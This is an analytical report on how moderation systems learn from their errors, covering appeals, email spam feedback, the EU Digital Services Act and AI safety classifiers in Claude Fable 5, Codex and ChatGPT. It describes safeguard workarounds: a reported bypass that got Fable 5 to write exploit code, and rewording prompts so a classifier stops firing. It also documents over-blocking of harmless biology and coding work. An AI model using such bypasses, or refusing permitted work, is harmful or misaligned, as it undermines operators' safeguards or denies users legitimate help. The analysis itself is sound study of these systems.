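In the example, the odds of error among appealed removals are 40 to 60. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the error rate for all removals is also 40%. If *w* is 10, the error rate is about 6%. If rule-breakers appeal twice as often as everyone else, perhaps because they earn money from their accounts and have nothing to lose by trying, the error rate is 57%. A platform that made appealing easier might attract more hopeless appeals, and its reversal rate would then fall without any change in the filter.

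Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they judge 80% of appeals correctly, whether the removal was right or wrong. If they reverse 40% of the 30,000 appealed removals, then 10,000 of those removals were wrong. Reviewers would reverse 8,000 of these, along with 4,000 removals that were right, so a third of the resulting error labels would be false. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022), an account of one of the company's own reports, describes human moderators as a major source of error alongside AI systems.

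People also appeal most when a decision harms them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews social media decisions, covers a year of disputes in its *Transparency Report* (2026). People wanted an account restored in 44% of the disputes it could consider, and a post or other content restored in 16%. Losing an account can cut off friends or income, while losing one post usually matters less. An operator that learned only from appeals would therefore hear mostly about the mistakes that hurt people most, rather than its most common ones.

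### Mistaken and dishonest reports

Email is a good place to study the quality of user reports, because webmail providers feed them straight back into the filter. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes how services such as Yahoo! Mail train their filters on messages that users mark as spam or not spam, although most users mark very few.

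Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested what happens when some of those labels are wrong. The best filters of the time were nearly perfect when given error-free feedback, but noisy feedback could harm or even break them, including recent winners of a leading competition. The researchers then modified the filters to tolerate wrong labels. This worked when they had added the errors at random, but errors made by real people remained a difficult problem.

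Human errors are probably harder to handle than random ones because they follow a pattern. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* (2009) found that label errors in email depend heavily on a message's content. Random errors spread over all kinds of mail tend to cancel out, but if people regularly mark newsletters they once signed up for as spam, the filter will learn to classify newsletters as spam.

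The errors can also be biased in one direction. Virus Bulletin (2006) described SpamOrHam, a website that showed visitors random messages from a public collection of 92,189 and asked them to click "spam", "ham" (legitimate mail) or "not sure". Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, later compared the visitors' labels for about 80,000 messages with labels carefully prepared by experts. Judged against the experts' labels, visitors marked 10.5% of the legitimate messages as spam but only 4.2% of the spam as legitimate. A filter trained on their votes would tend to become too strict. The actual recipients might have done better, though, since the visitors were judging strangers' mail.

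Bad labels do even more damage when an operator uses them to measure a filter. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of a filter that gets 0.5% of messages wrong. If 6% of the labels are wrong, its error rate will appear to be between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with twice the error rate will appear to get between 5% and 7% wrong, so it could look more accurate than the first. They advise training filters on the labels that users naturally provide, errors included, and measuring them with more accurate ones. For a safety filter, that would mean training on appeals but estimating the error rate from a careful audit.

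Some reports are dishonest. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues found that spammers used hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. These votes caused the filter to treat spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same addresses for longer. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from an AI model has the same reason to report a correct block as a mistake. One defence is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved reliable, as *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposed for email. A patient attacker could still build a good record by first reporting genuine mistakes.

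Silence is also hard to interpret. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, warn against treating a user's silence as agreement, because the user may be busy, lazy or gone. They found that standard methods for combining people's judgements handle this ambiguity poorly, and designed one that allows for it. When an intervention is hidden, users may also be silent because they don't know it happened.

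### Removals at Meta

Social networks usually tell users when they remove a post, so the early steps of the chain should work well there. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company made millions of removals a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten may have been mistakes. That would be hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day, not counting Meta's actions against large spam attacks.

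Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction had passed 75% by August. The company audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and gave other classifiers more signals to use. It also raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta doesn't list learning from appeals among these steps. Appeals and restored posts both fell, as one would expect if Meta was making fewer mistakes.

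Harmful content rose only slightly over the first quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what users viewed, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. If Meta could halve its US mistakes with so small a rise in harmful content, its filters had probably been too strict. Yet users had been able to appeal for most of the preceding years, so appeals had not kept the filters well tuned. Some of the change also came from a new policy of relying more on users to report less serious violations before Meta acted.

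Meta has since begun to publish the worldwide precision of its removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures for mid-2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one Facebook removal in eleven was wrong. Meta also says its wrong removals are less than 0.1% of everything people post, a measure close to a false positive rate.

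Appeals alone can't measure this kind of precision, because it also covers removals that nobody appealed. EU users challenged 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time, according to a European Commission spokesperson quoted in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. By comparison, Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. Under the odds formula, these figures would be consistent if wrongly treated users were about two to five times as likely to appeal as those whose removals were correct. The comparison is rough because one figure includes TikTok and covers only the EU, and reviewers will have decided some appeals wrongly.

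### Facebook and YouTube in 2020

When the pandemic sent content reviewers home in the spring of 2020, Facebook and YouTube handled appeals differently. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company let its automated systems remove more videos, accepting that some would be harmless, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check. It kept appeals open and assigned extra staff to them. Facebook said in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that it "couldn't always offer" appeals. Users could still tell the company that they disagreed, and it reviewed many of these cases.

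The digital-rights group EFF took figures for Instagram, which Facebook also owned, from the August report. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gave the number of appeals on YouTube.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Instagram, alleged terrorist content** | | |
| Removed | 440,000 | 380,000 |
| Appealed | 8,100 | 0 |
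| Restored after an appeal | 500 | 0 |
| Restored without an appeal | 190 | 70 |
| **YouTube, all videos** | | |
| Appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Restored after an appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

On YouTube, the reversal rate for appeals rose from 25% to 50%, which supported the company's expectation that its automated systems would be less accurate. The rise doesn't show how much less accurate they were, partly because YouTube also stopped penalising most accounts for videos removed without human review, which may have changed who appealed. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the 11 million removals reported in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and the 161,000 restored videos were about 1.5% of the total.

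Instagram restored 690 items in the first quarter and 70 in the second. Most of the drop came from the loss of appeals, but Facebook also found fewer mistakes by itself, presumably because it had fewer reviewers. The drop was even sharper for images removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. Users won about 16,200 appeals over such images in the first quarter. In the second, Instagram removed about half as many images and restored only 10.

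Instagram's count of zero appeals is partly due to how Meta defined an appeal. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company didn't count users' statements of disagreement as appeals between early 2020 and early 2022, because it couldn't promise to review them. Meta was therefore still getting some user feedback, even though it restored little content in these two categories.

However, an operator can evidently find a very large number of its own mistakes without appeals, as Facebook itself did. In the first quarter it acted on 6.3 million pieces of alleged terrorist content, received about 180,000 appeals and restored about 199,000 items. In the second it acted on 8.7 million and restored 533,000, none of them because of an appeal. The share restored roughly doubled, to 6%, while appeals almost stopped. Facebook seems more likely to have restored these half a million posts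 by undoing one big error than by reviewing each post separately, and staff may discover an error of that size in ways that would miss a small one.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) supports several steps of the chain. Article 17 helps users notice a decision and know who made it. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a provider must give users its reasons when it removes their content, suspends their account or demotes a post. A platform that reduces someone's reach without notice, as X did to the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić, breaks the chain at the start.

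The duty doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", roughly what most people call spam. That exception makes sense for real spammers, but a platform has to decide who they are, often with a classifier. If the classifier mistakes a charity's newsletter for spam, the charity is entitled to an explanation but may not get one, because the platform believes the exception applies.

Article 20 covers complaints to the platform itself. Users have at least six months to complain, and in Prighter's copy of the law that period begins on the day the platform informs them of its decision. The platform must make complaining easy and handle complaints promptly and diligently. Article 21 also lets users take disputes to independent bodies, usually for free. Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but aren't bound by their decisions.

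The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in about two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

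The number is small partly because many users don't know these bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) called them "Europe's best-kept secret". The 2026 edition found no progress, although the law requires platforms to tell users about them. TikTok said it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, but didn't reply when the dispute bodies asked again that December. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission separately issued preliminary findings on platforms' appeal systems. Shortfalls could lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

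When disputes do arrive, the reviewer often can't see what the platform removed. Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform hadn't supplied the material, so the Centre found for the user by default. Most of these default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent the material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. A default decision may help the user, but it isn't an error label, because nobody has checked whether the platform was wrong.

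In the 2,907 cases it could examine, the Centre disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the default decisions would raise this to 88%. About three quarters of the examined cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them, so neither figure measures how often a filter wrongly blocks content. For these possible misses, the Centre disagreed 63% of the time, including in 121 of 227 YouTube cases. It disagreed with 52% of the nearly 600 decisions on removed posts and other content.

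Three campaign groups that monitor hate speech also brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre examined, and it sided with them in 68% of those cases. Such groups look for posts they think break the rules, so their results can point to a weakness in moderation but can't show how common it is.

A verdict then has to reach the platform and change what it does. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, was written by staff of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and of the moderation company Tremau. It reports that after a User Rights case, TikTok ended up treating the content as the body recommended almost 90% of the time, but Meta's platforms did so only about 13% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions on the three hate-speech groups' disputes. It began accepting disputes about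 demoted posts only in March 2026, so its published results contain almost nothing about reduced reach.

### Repairing a case and improving a filter

In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the decision, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. Every step the photographer could see had worked, but it isn't public whether a classifier had flagged the photo, or whether Facebook became any better at recognising pictures like it. The Centre also recommended showing the photo only to adults, so a simple "harmless" label would be incomplete, and a classifier that can only remove a picture or leave it alone couldn't properly learn the distinction.

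The three articles of the Digital Services Act require platforms to explain, reconsider and sometimes reverse individual decisions, but don't require anyone to retrain a classifier or change its threshold afterwards. The 50 million reversals are good evidence that appeals correct individual decisions, but the Commission's figures don't show how many reversals led a platform to change a filter.

Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could study trends in the rulings and use them to adjust thresholds or train moderators. This is plausible, but they give no example of a platform that has done it. Both of their employers would also benefit if platforms took the rulings more seriously. The evidence is better for email, where user labels are part of the training data by design. Even there, Sculley and Cormack's results show that more feedback can make a filter worse if enough of it is wrong.

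YouTube trains its classifiers on human verdicts, but most of these don't come from appeals. In normal times, its reviewers check videos that the automated systems have flagged, and each quarter they find millions that break no rule. These verdicts are error labels on false positives, and YouTube gets them without users having to appeal. Even in the spring of 2020, when reversals were unusually common, appeals contributed only 161,000 such labels.

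A platform could test whether reversed decisions improve a classifier by training two copies, adding the reversals to the training data of only one, and comparing them on a random sample of posts that careful reviewers had labelled. None of the Meta, YouTube or Commission figures above comes from such a test, so the claim that reversals improve moderation classifiers remains unproven.

Appeals should still help, because they can lead an operator to particular faults. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 false positives in the first example come from one fault, such as a classifier that flags any question copied from a certain biology textbook. The operator could expect three or four confirmed complaints about it with visible blocks, but only 0.06 with silent rerouting. A random audit of 100 false positives would turn up about one such question, and the auditor might not notice that it came from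 the textbook, whereas a student who appealed could name the book.

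## Visible blocks and announced fallbacks in AI models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers fired. It later narrowed the classifiers considerably, so the model is a useful case for studying how much visible notices help an operator correct its mistakes.

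### From flag to notice

The classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and can stop an answer partway through. When one fires, another model usually takes over and the user is told. At launch, that model was always Opus 4.8, which is less capable and so less useful to an attacker.

After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The classifier may then fire again, because the flagged message remains in the conversation. According to Anthropic, users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves, which makes the intervention more like a visible block.

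A notice doesn't always show what set off the classifier, which checks everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and stored memories. A student who attaches a biology chapter and asks for help with its punctuation could see a notice even though the question isn't about biology. If the student complained, a reviewer who looked only at the question wouldn't be able to tell what caused the notice either.

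More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, according to Anthropic's early data. The remaining share, under 5%, isn't a false positive rate, because some flags were correct and one session can contain many requests.

### What developers receive

Companies that build products on Fable 5 through its application programming interface (API) get more detail than ordinary users. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request produces a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category code such as "bio" or "cyber" and a short human-readable explanation. Nothing else happens unless the developer has set up a fallback, in which case the response names the model that answered, marks where one model handed over to the other, and lists every attempt.

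One category covers work on building AI models, where Anthropic at first hid its interventions. When it agreed to make them visible, it also promised to give API users a reason for each refusal, as the software blogger Willison recorded.

Developers still have to read these records carefully. Fable's own refusals carry the same stop reason as a classifier's block, so only the category code distinguishes them, and that code is sometimes blank. After a fallback, the system stores which model took over for about an hour and can send later messages directly to that model. If the classifier fires on the third question of a twenty-question conversation, Opus may answer eighteen questions while the record contains a single handover marker. A developer who counted markers would badly underestimate how much of the conversation the weaker model had handled. The last seventeen questions also provide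 no evidence about the accuracy of Fable's classifier, because it never checked them.

All this information goes to the developer, who decides what to pass on. If a tutoring app runs on Fable 5 and doesn't display the switch, the student's question is rerouted without the student knowing, even though Anthropic announced the fallback to the developer. The student therefore can't report the error. The developer could, but doesn't know that the question came from an exam.

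### The exam questions

The outside test that included the giraffe question used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sent the model each question in a separate session, with an instruction to reply only with a letter. The tester also sorted the subjects into three bands by how much blocking to expect.

| Band | Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's filter |
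|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Harmless but close to a restricted subject | High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| | College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| | College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Some blocks expected | Virology | 11 of 15 |
| | Computer security | 0 of 15 |

Eleven of the 43 blocks were in virology, where the tester expected them. The other 32 were in the middle band, where the filter blocked 71% of the questions, including one about how long muscles take to recover after intense exercise. Anthropic had already announced that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus, so the test mainly measured the effect of a known policy. It also showed that the filter let through many chemistry and medicine questions, and that the cybersecurity classifier did not block textbook questions about computer security. The tester suggested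 that this classifier might respond to code and practical instructions rather than concepts.

The overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, and a test made up entirely of philosophy questions would probably have produced a figure near zero. The samples are also small. If we treat the questions as random draws, which they weren't quite, the true blocking rate could be as low as 78% for high-school biology and as high as 8% for the harmless band. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the filter were equally likely to block questions in both subjects.

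The test also shows only how the classifier behaved at the time. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own servers and can change it without releasing a new model, so anyone who wants current figures has to run the questions again.

A tester can easily see which questions the filter flagged because every block produces a readable signal. Without one, the tester would have to infer the switch between models from the quality of the answers. Suppose Fable answers 95% of the questions correctly and Opus 93%. The tester would need roughly 2,200 questions on each side of the comparison to detect that difference reliably, and still wouldn't know which ones the filter had flagged.

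In this test, the programming tool returned an error stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, instead of an answer from Opus. Opus 4.8 would answer the same questions, so a student would have lost very little from a fallback. An error is harder to miss than a fallback, but it can halt a chain of automated tasks, and this one wrongly implied that the user was at fault for asking about giraffes.

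### The filters get stricter, then looser

Anthropic's first major change to the filters made them stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded on 12 June by restricting foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

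Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what the Amazon report described, and considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that this classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. One reported miss had led to a stricter filter in 18 days, while the corresponding improvement for people with harmless coding requests didn't come until September. The difference in speed is understandable when a government has restricted access to the product, but the same imbalance makes thresholds drift, because a powerful party was pressing for the miss to be corrected and the users affected by false positives were scattered.

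The biology filter, by contrast, became less restrictive. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to flag, to describe many harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, prepared new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology would now see far fewer fallbacks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

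Anthropic has described the resulting 85% reduction in two ways. In August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, compared with the filter at launch. The two reductions could differ. If a tenth of all biology fallbacks concerned professional research that the filter still blocks, an 85% cut in the others would reduce the total by about 77%.

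The September announcement introduced a new model, Fable 5.1, and a looser cybersecurity filter. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allowed people to use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Flagging a request to look for vulnerabilities had been correct under the old rules, so removing those flags lowers the number of interventions without making the classifier better at recognising harm. The announcement's summary is therefore misleading when it calls the whole reduction "60% fewer false positives".

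The baseline also matters, because Anthropic compared the new filter with Fable 5's previous one, apparently the version it had tightened in June. If the June change had raised interventions from 100 to 150 over a fixed number of sessions, a 60% cut would bring them down to 60, only 40% below the launch level.

Neither announcement gives a miss rate. Imagine the old biology filter produced 10,000 flags, 100 of them correct, and the new one produces 1,500. The new filter might still catch 99 of those 100 harmful requests or only 60, and Anthropic could report an 85% reduction in both cases. Anthropic did check that the biology classifier would still "generally" fire on harmful and dual-use research. For cybersecurity, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and reported no evidence of a critical way around the filter. Rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier seem more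 likely to improve accuracy than raising the threshold. But the public figures can't show how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

### Did the notices lead to the correction?

The timing fits the idea that visible errors get corrected. Anthropic announced its interventions, users complained, an outsider measured the problem, and the company narrowed the filters within three months.

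However, Anthropic had planned to do this anyway. It knew that its broad biology filter would frustrate legitimate users, and promised on the first day to reduce false positives. It already knew, without a student's complaint, that the filter would block questions about natural selection. Anthropic says the new training data came from the rewritten rules, and doesn't mention using complaints as training examples.

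Anthropic also had a source of evidence that didn't depend on notices. It required all traffic on Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, partly to help find false positives. Staff could have audited flagged requests in that store even if users hadn't known about the flags. Later billing rules suggest that the company does measure its errors. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that, at launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier refused before any output. By September it was charging for such refusals in biology and two other categories, saying that false positives were low there and that free refusals helped people attack the filters at scale. It hasn't published those false-positive rates.

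The best evidence that notices mattered is commercial. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data storage and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. They could give this reason because they had seen the interventions. If Fable had silently passed their requests to Opus, some would still have left, but they would probably have told Anthropic that the new model was overrated.

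The notices may well have sped up the correction or raised its priority, but there is little reason to think Anthropic would have kept the launch filter without them. They are more clearly useful to outsiders, because a user can see whether a harmless biology question still triggers a fallback, and a tester can repeat the 120 questions, without relying on Anthropic's own measurements.

### Codex and the limits of notices

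Notices and reporting buttons didn't prevent months of false flags in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the model GPT-5.3-Codex, explained that classifiers send suspicious cybersecurity traffic to a weaker model and might occasionally flag legitimate work. It asked users to report mistakes with the command /feedback. At the time, OpenAI was still adding notices of the switch to some of its apps.

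In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counted at least ten substantial complaints about false flags on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026. They came from people doing routine system administration, maintaining code on their own computers, working on government software, or defending systems they were authorised to protect. In late August, Vaughan wrote in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) that false flags were still an "occupational hazard" for security engineers.

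The ten complaints show that users could see a type of error and report it publicly for months without the error going away. Ten complaints chosen by one commentator can't show how common the errors were, and OpenAI had expected its measures to affect only a very small portion of traffic.

OpenAI corrected another fault in Codex much faster. In Codex, a separate automatic reviewer, Guardian, decides whether the agent may carry out a proposed action. On 9 July OpenAI released new instructions for Guardian, and according to Vaughan it began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. This error began suddenly with a particular release and had an obvious remedy, whereas the cybersecurity classifier's false flags had no such clear beginning, and reducing them could let through more attacks.

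The way Codex issued its notices may also have made the reports less informative. OpenAI explained in June 2026 that a high volume of risky-looking requests could trigger extra checks on everything an account sent to certain GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. Suppose a developer sends thirty borderline requests on Monday, which trigger an extra check on Tuesday when the developer asks Codex to rename a variable. If the developer gives Tuesday's answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI learns that renaming a variable is harmless, which the classifier may never have gotten wrong. Monday's flags, which might have been wrong, still have no error labels.

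Users had little to gain by reporting, either. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down helps improve its systems but doesn't immediately lift the account-level checks. When it withheld content, it advised users to try again with a narrower request. Vaughan suggested replacing words that seemed to trigger the classifier, such as calling "token exfiltration" a "credential leak". If that works, the developer gets an answer and has no reason to complain. OpenAI's log then contains a flagged request followed by a reworded one that got through, the same pattern an attacker testing the filter would leave.

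Both companies also offer vetted access to people whose legitimate work sets off the filters. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and it offers approved defenders access without them. This is a sensible way to help known security teams, but it doesn't correct the classifier for anyone else. It may also reduce the number of good reports, since approved professionals are among those best able to recognise a mistaken flag. OpenAI could recover some of that evidence by running the classifier in shadow mode on their work, where most flags would presumably be false.

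Access can also be hard to get. In one complaint on Vaughan's list, a user said that false flags had blocked the verification process itself. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, by dsebastien, mentions a software maintainer who applied twice and heard nothing back.

### Notices and reporting routes in late 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic had extended announced fallbacks to more of its models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest Fable model sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5.5, which now has a biology classifier similar to Fable 5's. OpenAI relies more on delays, refusals and temporary loss of access.

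| | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens after a flag | An older Opus model usually answers; attempts to extract the model's reasoning get a refusal | An extra check delays the answer and may stop it | A user or a whole organisation may lose access to a model for seven days |
| What the person sees | A notice, and the name of the model that answered | A notice of the check, or no answer | The error code "cyber_policy" |
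| How to report a mistake | "Send feedback" | Thumbs-down, or a message to support | A message to support |

Anthropic's notices are better suited to producing error labels because each is tied to a particular switch. OpenAI asks users who contact support to include the time, the model, the exact message and a request number if they have one, which should let a reviewer find the decision. But *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later and shorter version of OpenAI's June help page, omits the explanation of account-level checks, so readers are less likely to work out why a harmless request took so long.

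The API penalties are even harder to trace to one decision. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, the whole company may lose access when its traffic looks suspicious. An employee who appeals can honestly say that their own work was harmless, but may not know which colleague's request caused the suspension. If OpenAI restores access, it corrects the penalty but may not learn which flag was wrong.

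OpenAI warned before releasing GPT-6 Astra that the model's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that they may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. One safeguard monitors for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing, whereas on the API the task stops. These reviews are a promising source of labels because the person who set the task judges a specific action while the task is under way, although people in a hurry may approve actions without reading them.

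OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. The announcement doesn't mention telling the account holders. A security engineer with such an account would see the refusal but wouldn't know that the model might have answered the same question for someone else.

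## Silent rerouting: email and AI models

With an announced fallback, the user knows which model answered. Email providers have used less visible alternatives for decades. Email makes the options easy to compare because every message has a sender and a recipient, and the provider can inform either of them or neither.

### Refusing, filing and deleting mail

When one mail server offers a message to another, the receiving server replies with 250 to accept it or a code such as 550 to refuse it. If the message is refused, the sending server still has it and normally notifies its user that delivery failed. Once the receiving server accepts a message, it can put it in the inbox, file it as junk or delete it, and the sender sees the same response in each case.

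| What the provider does | Who can notice a mistake | How the correction reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the message | The sender, from the failure notice | The sender has to find someone at the provider to tell, or get the recipient to complain |
| Files it as junk | The recipient, by looking in the folder | The recipient clicks "not junk" |
| Accepts it, then deletes it | Nobody, unless the two people get in touch some other way | One of them has to ask the provider to search its logs |

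Refusing messages is probably best for the people writing to each other, but sending them to the junk folder gives the provider more information about its filter's errors. Suppose a provider wrongly stops 1,000 messages (all numbers here are invented). If it refuses them, 700 senders might read the failure notice and reach the recipient by phone or from another address. Hardly any would report the mistake, because most aren't the provider's customers and they have already solved their problem. If the provider files the messages as junk, recipients might find only 300 of them. But if they click "not junk" on half of those, the provider gets 150 error labels.

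A provider that counted only those clicks as errors would report 150 mistakes instead of 1,000. Some recipients never looked in the folder, and others read the message there without clicking anything. Many providers also empty junk folders automatically, after which recipients can no longer find the message. Sculley's experiments covered the extreme case, in which users never open the folder and the filter can only become stricter.

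### The mail standard on silent deletion

*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, makes a server responsible for delivering or passing on any message it accepts with a 250 reply. If the server then fails to do so, it must send a failure notice to the return address.

Servers traditionally either deliver mail or return it. Klensin concedes that this may no longer be practical when unwanted bulk mail vastly outnumbers wanted mail, so the standard allows silent deletion. But he calls silent deletion "extremely dangerous" and would reserve it for messages that the operator is very confident are seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, keeps the warning and adds messages that "pose a significant risk" to the exceptions. Klensin does not object to filtering itself, since he accepts that a site may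 refuse mail for any technical or operational reason that makes sense to its operators.

He gives this warning because misuse of silent deletion could undermine confidence in email as a whole. If servers always deliver or return mail, a sender who gets no failure notice can assume that the message arrived. Once some servers delete mail silently, the lack of a notice is only weak evidence of delivery, even for messages that did arrive. This has already largely happened. Tillotson writes in *Spam bounces considered harmful*, advice for British universities and colleges, that senders can no longer realistically expect a failure notice for undeliverable mail.

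The requirement of very high confidence is also hard to meet once deletion has started, because an operator can't check messages it has destroyed. To be reasonably sure that at most one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake, it would have to check about 30,000 of the messages and find no mistakes. It could first file the same kind of message as junk for a few months, or hold copies for staff to inspect, and start deleting only if the checks went well. Even then, it would need to keep checking a sample, because legitimate mail changes over time.

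Spammers forge return addresses, so if a server accepts a forged message and then sends a failure notice, the notice goes to a stranger. Klensin therefore advises against sending notices about hostile content unless the site is confident they will be useful.

A mail server can avoid sending notices to strangers by deciding whether to refuse a message before accepting it. In 2006 a university administrator asked on a network operators' mailing list whether a server was supposed to keep the connection open during spam scanning just so it could refuse a message. srs (2006) replied in *Spam filtering bcps* that a server can refuse a message as soon as it has received the full text, and named mail software that already did this. The refusal then goes to the connected machine. If that machine is an ordinary mail server, it tells its user, and if it is running a spammer's program, no stranger gets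 a notice.

AI companies can notify users more easily than email providers can notify senders, since a notice in a chat goes to the person who typed the request. A silent switch between models is harder to notice than deleted mail because the user still gets a reply, whereas an email sender who gets none may eventually phone to ask why.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT that moved some messages to a different model. The Decoder reported that users weren't notified. Users found out by checking which model had handled their messages, and identified one called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A user named Lex tested the router and found that it often moved harmless emotional or personal messages, and others confirmed similar results. Requests that might concern something illegal appeared to go to another hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini".

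Willison (2025) reproduced the reply from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on 28 September. Turley said the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He didn't promise to notify users of a switch or let them turn off the routing. TechRadar reported that users couldn't disable it at the time.

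Disclosure on request does little for users who have no reason to ask. It may not help suspicious users much either, because the router chooses a model separately for each message. A user who asks which model is active may learn only which one is handling that question, not which one wrote the odd reply two messages earlier. Asking might even cause a switch, since Lex found that messages about the model's persona or awareness did so.

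Models' answers about themselves can also be unreliable. In the forum thread *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to copy out the knowledge cutoff in its instructions. The user got the same date, June 2024, with two different models and believed the date was wrong. ChatGPT may have answered Turley's question more reliably than that, but with a label on each reply, users wouldn't have had to rely on its answer.

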